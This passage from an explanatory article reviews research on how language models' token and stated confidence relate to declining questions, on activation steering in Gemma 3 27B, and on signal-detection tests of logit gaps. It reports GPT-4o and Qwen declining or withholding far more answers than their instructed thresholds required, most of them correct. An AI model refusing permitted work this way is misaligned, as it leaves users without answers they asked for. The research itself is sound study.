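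Confidence still explained only a modest part of the behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate of declining and 1 means perfect prediction, token confidence alone scored 0.106. GPT-4o also didn't choose very well which questions to answer. It declined more than half of them, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest token confidence, its accuracy would have been about 80%. (This is a rough estimate from the AUROC, and assumes that confidence has a bell-shaped distribution among both right and wrong answers.)

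### Stated confidence also predicts declining

Stated confidence predicted which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers took token confidence and the other measures into account. For GPT-4o, token confidence and the other measures together scored 0.153 on the same scale. Replacing token confidence with stated confidence gave 0.148. Using both gave 0.215, so stated confidence and token confidence each contained information about the decision that the other lacked.

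This is surprising because GPT-4o's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.546). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models evaluate their answers in a way that affects their decisions but isn't captured by the answer probabilities. On this view, a model can act on its assessment of an answer even when that assessment is poor.

But the two behaviours could also have a common cause. If post-training has made a model cautious about questions on obscure awards, for example, the model might both give its answers low ratings and decline to answer, without having evaluated any particular answer. The researchers' measures of topic and wording only partly rule this out, because they capture 23% of the variation in the numerical representations of the questions.

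In Gemma 3 27B, the vector just before the answer in the first phase contained information beyond token and stated confidence that helped predict which questions the model would later decline. This additional information predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.77. It was not extra knowledge of which answers were right, since the part of the correctness probe's output that the two confidence scores didn't explain predicted the decision no better than chance.

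Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the additional information is. It may concern how plausible the options look as a set. The second-phase prompt offered option 5 for cases where no answer was clearly correct, so a model might have chosen it because options like "Golden Gate" made the question look faulty. The model could make that judgement about the question without first assessing its confidence in its own answer.

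GPT-4o's token confidence predicted its decisions much better after temperature scaling than before (0.153 against 0.063, with the other measures included). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that scaling gives a better reading of the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that scaling spreads out values that were bunched together near 1. With two options, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, but they come from logit gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. At a temperature of 4.1, they become 0.75 and 0.84, which are easier to distinguish in a statistical model.

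### Steering the decision

In the third phase, the researchers tried to show that confidence causes the decision, which correlations can't establish. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used the open model Gemma 3 27B.

To find a direction for confidence, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have declined, and calculated a margin for each:

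$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's confidence in option $i$, and $C_{\text{decline}}$ is its confidence in option 5. The researchers averaged Gemma's internal vectors over 25 questions with large margins and subtracted the average over 25 questions with small margins. Adding this difference to Gemma's vectors should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

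They then tested this on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of them. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering, as we would expect if steering towards high confidence made it answer questions it was less sure of.

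The experiment shows that the vector causally affects whether Gemma declines. It is less clear that the vector represents confidence, because the margin used to find it includes the probability of declining. A vector that only biased Gemma against choosing option 5 would also have reduced the share of questions it declined.

Some evidence counts against this simpler explanation. Average confidence in the chosen answer was 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group, while average confidence in option 5 was 0.12 and 0.27 respectively, so most of the difference in margin came from confidence in the answer. Steering also had its largest effect around layer 31, well before the model's last layer, so it probably did more than adjust the final score of option 5.

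Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from option 5 to the real answers and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

This analysis doesn't resolve the problem, because its intermediate step was the change in the margin, and the margin's sign determined whether Gemma declined. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when option 5 was more probable than any of the four answers, which made the margin negative. Even if the vector only made option 5 less likely, the margin would rise, Gemma would decline less often, and the analysis would attribute much of the effect to confidence.

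A better test would be to find the confidence direction in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to decline, and then apply it in the second. If the same direction also raised Gemma's stated confidence and the prices it would pay for bets on its answers, the effect would be hard to explain as just avoiding option 5.

### Telling the model how sure it must be

In the last phase, the researchers told each model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be correct. The model was to give the answer only if the estimate was above a threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5 to ask for expert help. The researchers tested thresholds from 0% to 100%.

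GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as strongly as the threshold did. However, it was much more cautious than the instructions required. If $C$ is its scaled token confidence in percent, the threshold at which it declined half the time was about

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o declined about half of the questions at that confidence even when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. If it had followed the instruction using its scaled token confidence, $T_{50}$ would have equalled $C$. The corresponding weight on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so only DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold roughly equal weight.

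Kumaran and colleagues used a different prompt for Gemma because, with the original wording, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and changes in the threshold had no significant effect. They had another language model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%, where it declined every question.

Choosing the prompt this way doesn't guarantee that confidence will predict decisions at lower thresholds, so the result for Gemma isn't simply an effect of the selection. But Gemma's confidence guided its behaviour under some wordings and hardly at all under another that meant the same. The researchers also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their finding that confidence guided every model they analysed therefore provides little evidence about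 models that rarely decline.

### Why errors on easy items should carry low confidence

A signal could predict both whether a model answers correctly and whether it declines to answer, without being the right kind of quantity to measure confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues address this with statistical decision confidence, a framework from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the evidence available inside the system making the choice.

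Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches has more contrast. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference, positive if the right patch has more and negative if the left one does. She doesn't perceive $\Delta$ exactly. Her internal evidence is

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. An ideal observer chooses "right" if $d$ is positive and "left" if it is negative, and is more confident the further $d$ is from zero.

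With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, her choices would look like this:

| True difference | Share of choices that are right | Average size of $d$ when right | Average size of $d$ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

(With no true difference, "right" means matching an answer chosen at random.) The last column falls because she makes a mistake only when the noise outweighs the true difference. When the difference is large, noise that strong is rare, and it usually outweighs the difference only slightly. Her evidence for the wrong answer is then weak, so an ideal observer should have low confidence when she makes an error on an easy item.

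For a language model, Kumaran and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. If the gap reflects this kind of internal evidence, it should have four properties, which they call signatures:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
- The gap between the logits moves steadily in favour of an answer as the evidence for it gets stronger.
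- Among equally difficult items, the model is right more often when the gap is larger.
- As items get easier, the gap grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

The last signature is called the folded X, after the shape its two lines make on a graph. It is the hardest to satisfy because a signal can predict accuracy well without showing it. For example, a signal might be larger on easy items, whether the answer was right or wrong, and still be larger on average for right answers.

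### Contrast, cities and blurred scenes

People respond differently to the same picture because their perception is noisy, but a language model computes the same logits each time. To create variation at a fixed level of difficulty, the researchers made many pictures with the same difference in contrast but different random patterns. They used similar methods for two other tasks, judging which of two circles was larger and judging whether a shape was more angular or more round.

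Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures on all three tasks. On the contrast task, its logit gap rose with the true difference when it was right (a slope of 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (−1.11). Gemma 3 12B also showed them, except that on the contrast task its gap on wrong answers barely changed as the items got easier. Gemma 4 12B showed the expected pattern on contrast and shape, but the researchers excluded its circle-size results because it did little better than chance. They tested Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, on only one of these tasks, contrast. It showed a clear folded X when they cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer.

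The shape task is weaker evidence about accuracy because its "errors" were departures from each model's own usual boundary between angular and round. That boundary was the point where the model tended to switch answers, which was much closer to a full circle for Qwen than for Gemma 3.

A question about which of two cities has more people is closer to the Fincher example, because the model has to use what it has learned. Qwen was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 such questions. As the difference in population increased, its logit gap grew on the questions it got right and shrank on those it got wrong, and Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern more strongly. In both models, the gap only weakly predicted whether an individual answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. A signal can therefore have the properties of internal evidence even when that evidence is poor.

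The researchers also tested Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 on pictures of several objects, asking whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a certain object was present. They blurred the pictures to make the questions harder. Answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be right, even among pictures with similar blur. But the folded X did not appear, because the gap on wrong answers stayed about the same as the pictures became clearer, except on Qwen's counting questions, where it grew.

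Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it doesn't correspond to $\Delta$, and they can't derive what an ideal observer would do. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the strictest test applies only when researchers can specify the evidence for each answer. Nobody knows how to do this for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", so we can't yet use the framework to determine what the model's logit gap represents there.

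Like the earlier program that counted film titles, a program that subtracts the readings of two slightly faulty contrast sensors could have all four signatures without believing anything. Kumaran and colleagues claim only that the logit gap contains the information needed to work out the probability of being right, not that the model uses this information as a probability.

### Told to withhold answers below 60%

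In one of their experiments, after Qwen had judged which patch had more contrast, the researchers showed it the picture and its answer again. They told it to withhold the answer unless it thought the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct, although withholding it would disappoint the user.

Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were right, up from 92.2% before it could withhold any.

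A calibrated model that followed the instruction would have withheld far fewer answers. The answers it withheld would be right at most 60% of the time, so with an overall accuracy of 92.2%, it could withhold at most 19.5% of its answers, even if all the others were right. Qwen's logit gaps contained the information needed to follow the instruction, since fitting a single temperature turned them into well-calibrated confidences.

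Qwen's decisions did follow the ranking of the logit gaps. The size of the gap was a better predictor of which answers Qwen withheld than the difficulty of the picture was (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796). Kumaran and colleagues also compared Qwen's choices with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest gaps. The two agreed on 91.6% of items, but two unrelated rules that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on 78% by chance. If the rule withheld as many answers as Qwen did, it would have given about two thirds of the answers Qwen gave.

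Qwen's signal therefore ranked its answers well, but Qwen didn't use it as a calibrated probability with a 60% cutoff. The researchers had chosen 60% by trial and error, because Qwen gave almost every answer under more permissive prompts and withheld almost every answer under stricter ones. The instruction seems to have changed how often Qwen withheld answers without setting a particular standard of accuracy.

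This experiment can't exclude the possibility that Qwen followed the instruction but was badly underconfident, and so gave most of its answers less than a 60% chance of being right. Researchers could test this by asking Qwen for the probability that each answer was right. The explanation would be more plausible if Qwen stated probabilities below 60% for the answers it withheld and above 60% for those it gave. The result also comes from one small model on one task, although GPT-4o was similarly overcautious with instructed thresholds.

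### Bets and changes of mind

Kumaran and colleagues cite *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026) for evidence that a model's confidence predicts whether it later changes its answer. They call this evidence correlational, so it can't show that low confidence causes the change.

Smolin and Wilder's experiments with hypothetical bets, described earlier, are better evidence of a common state than the abstention results alone, because a vector that only made the model avoid option 5 wouldn't explain consistent bets about kidney disease.

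Those experiments mostly measured whether the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order. A model could do well with the right ranking but the wrong scale, as Qwen did when it withheld answers. To test the scale, a researcher could offer a model, at several prices, a ticket that pays $1 if its answer is right. A model that is 80% sure and maximizes its expected winnings should buy at 70 cents and refuse at 90. If it refused at any price above 46 cents, its bets would be as cautious as GPT-4o's decisions to decline.

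### A probability or the strength of the evidence

The four signatures don't show whether the logit gap is a posterior probability, meaning the probability of being right given the evidence, or just the raw strength of the evidence. These differ when some evidence is more reliable than other evidence. Psychologists disagree about the same question for human confidence.

Suppose the true difference in contrast is always either 1 or −1, with equal probability. An observer whose internal evidence is $d$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, should give her choice a probability of

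$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|d|/\sigma^2}}$$

This has the same form as the softmax with two options. If $d$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 1, she should be 88% sure. If the pictures are less clear and $\sigma$ is 2, she should be only 62% sure with the same internal evidence. If her confidence depended only on the strength of the evidence, it would be the same in both cases.

At a fixed level of reliability, both kinds of signal rank items in the same order, so both produce all four signatures. Kumaran and colleagues say that telling them apart requires an experiment that varies reliability separately from the difference in contrast. If the gap is a posterior probability, a gap of a given size should correspond to the same accuracy however reliable the evidence is, whereas if it is raw strength, accuracy at that gap should fall as the evidence gets less reliable.

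Work on temperature scaling offers a hint about what the logit gap measures on factual questions. Jin and colleagues argued that a temperature fitted on one subject generally doesn't work on another, which means that the same gap goes with different accuracy in different subjects. We would expect this if the gap measured raw strength and the model's information were more reliable in some subjects than in others, but it could also happen if post-training had distorted the probabilities more in some subjects. If the gap does measure raw strength, how sure the model should be about the Fincher question depends on the reliability of its information about films as well as on the logits for "Yes" and "No".
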